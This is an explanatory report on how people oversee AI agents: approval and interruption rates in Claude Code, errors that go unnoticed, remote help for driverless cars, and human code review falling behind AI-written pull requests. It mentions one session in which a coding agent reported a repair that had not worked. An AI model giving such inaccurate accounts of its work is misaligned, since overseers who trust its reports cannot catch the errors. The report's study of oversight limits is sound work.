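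Outside Anthropic, people supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9 percent of the agent's turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn is everything the agent does between one message from the user and the next time it stops.) According to Anthropic, this is because new users approve each action in advance and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also choose harder tasks.

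Interruptions can rise per turn while falling per action if each turn contains more actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each user message led to about ten agent actions on average. The typical number was five when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and twelve when they seemed to be an expert. If new and experienced users differed in the same way, new users would interrupt once every 100 actions and experienced users once every 133. This is only an illustration, because the two studies sort people differently.

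The same study found that people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and only 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it. Success also depended on what users knew. The records confirmed success, for example by showing that tests passed, in 15 percent of sessions with novices, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users with at least intermediate knowledge. Among sessions that ran into trouble, the rate was 4 percent for novices and 15 percent for experts. An hour of one person's supervision can therefore be worth much more than an hour of another's, which a count of hours or interventions doesn't capture.

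#### Questions from the agent

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* reports that Claude Code stops to ask the user something more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, while users' own interruptions rise only slightly. So as people give the agent harder work, they spend more of their time answering its questions.

A more capable agent would still have to ask some of these questions, because even a perfect programmer would have to ask which of two good designs the customer prefers. When Claude Code stopped by itself, it offered the user a choice between approaches in 35 percent of cases, asked about a vague or incomplete request in 13 percent, and needed a password or some other form of access in 12 percent.

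Not every interruption is a correction. In 32 percent of cases, users interrupted to supply missing technical information or correct something. In 17 percent, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent because they already had the help they needed.

People can also give better answers when an agent asks them less often. Anthropic found that people sometimes stop paying attention to approval requests when a task involves dozens of them. Claude Code now has a mode in which the agent presents its whole plan first and the user edits or approves it once. A plan takes longer to read than a single command, so the total time spent on approvals falls more slowly than the number of approvals.

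### Errors that nobody noticed

An intervention requires both an error and a person who notices it. Suppose Anthropic's staff noticed 80 percent of the agent's errors in August. If the agent had made as many errors in December but the staff had noticed only 49 percent of them, interventions would still have fallen from 5.4 to 3.3.

This is probably not the whole explanation, because the success rate doubled. But Claude judged whether each task had succeeded from the session records, which don't show flaws that appear a month later. In its June study, Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see what happens to the code after a session, or whether anyone uses it.

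In one session from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, the agent reported that it had repaired a feature. The user tried the feature, found it still broken and sent a screenshot. If the user hadn't tried it, the session would have looked like a successful repair that needed no correction.

The average per session has other weaknesses. It doesn't show whether sessions became longer or shorter, or how much time each intervention took. People may also have changed the kind of work they gave the agent.

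A company could estimate the number of unnoticed errors by checking a random sample of the actions nobody had objected to. But this again requires people to spend many hours finding rare errors. If one in 10,000 of these actions contains an error, reviewers would have to check about 100,000 actions to find ten errors. At ten minutes per action, that would take nearly 17,000 hours.

Most of the unnoticed errors may do little harm. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 percent of the actions agents take through its public API can't be undone. Still, that is about 8,000 of the almost one million actions in the sample behind the estimate.

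### Remote help for driverless cars

With driverless cars, by contrast, a few people help many vehicles remotely and don't watch them continuously. According to Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026. The company's 3,000 cars provided more than 400,000 rides and drove over four million miles a week.

There is one assistant for about 43 cars. With seventy assistants on duty at all times, they work a total of 11,760 hours a week, or about 1.8 minutes per ride. If the cars average 20 miles an hour, safety drivers would have to spend 200,000 hours a week in them, 17 times as long.

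The 1.8 minutes include time assistants spend waiting for requests, so the help itself takes less. The figure excludes the work of mechanics, cleaners and other staff who keep the cars running. Waymo describes remote assistants as a small part of the workforce that supports its fleet.

A ratio like this is possible because the cars don't depend on a quick answer. In reply to questions from Senator Edward Markey, Waymo explained that a car asks for advice when a situation is ambiguous, but keeps driving itself and can reject the advice. The car usually resolves the question before anyone answers. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told the senator that a truck would make a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody responded. The delays that make human takeovers dangerous matter much less here.

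Waymo reports that its cars ask for help less often per mile than they used to, but it gives no figures. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all seven companies the senator asked refused to disclose how often people help their vehicles. Without those figures, the number of assistants per car is only a rough guide to how much help the cars need.

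Even published counts can be hard to interpret. A letter from Senator Edward J. Markey's office cites a former Waymo operator who reportedly had to step in about 30 times a day. Waymo reported only 21 disengagements, cases in which the automated system stopped driving, in more than 600,000 miles for all of 2020. Nobody has publicly explained the difference, but the two figures may cover different kinds of events.

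Remote help can also introduce errors. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant. The car could have rejected the information.

Average workloads also don't show the busy periods. Zoox, another robotaxi company, monitors how busy its remote staff are and takes cars out of service when there aren't enough staff to help them. Human time can therefore limit the size of a fleet even if each car rarely needs help.

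### When checking can't keep up

Software companies face a similar limit when agents write most of the code. To change a shared program, a programmer submits a *pull request*, which a colleague usually reviews before the change is added. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the average developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and AI had written about 90 percent of them.

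The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold because more people were submitting them, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle, and the typical pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61. The table applies the company's review rates to 100 pull requests in the earlier period and to the corresponding 310 in the later one.

| | Earlier | April 2026 |
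|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19 | 260 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more code in total, but nine times as many pull requests went through without human review. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. Human attention per pull request fell because reviewers had reached their limit, and nobody had shown that the code needed less attention.

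The reduction in human review did no visible harm. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers weren't especially likely to submit a repair soon after an AI-written change. He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, but they warn that these measures miss many defects, service failures and problems that make code harder to maintain. Less human review also means fewer chances to notice errors.

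He and colleagues studied one company that was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending for it. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, found similar pressure at a much larger one. They interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Of those who could compare their work with the time before AI-written code, 56 percent found it harder to keep up with reviews and 22 percent found it easier. More of them reported an increase than a decrease in three other problems:

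| Problem | More often than before | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| My review was less thorough than I wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The author couldn't explain a change | 49% | 26% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |

These are opinions, and only 9 percent of the people invited took part, so those under the most pressure may have been more likely to answer. But the opinions fit the changes that He and colleagues measured in the other company's records.

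The interviews also suggest that reviewers have lost a quick way of deciding where to look. They used to check a change less closely if its author was experienced and usually wrote good code. Now they often can't tell how much of a change the author wrote, or even read. One developer described having to check every pull request as if an intern had written it. In terms of the formula, reviewers have to look at a larger share of the observations to find the same number of errors.

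AI reviewers haven't solved the problem so far. Most developers who used AI for reviewing believed it made their reviews better and faster. Yet they had slightly more trouble keeping up than those who didn't use it, perhaps because people with too many reviews are more likely to turn to AI. One of the remedies developers rated most useful was having authors and automated tools check a change before it reaches a reviewer. If the author does the checking, part of the human time moves from the reviewer to the author, although an author who knows what the change was for may need less time than a reviewer who has to work that out.
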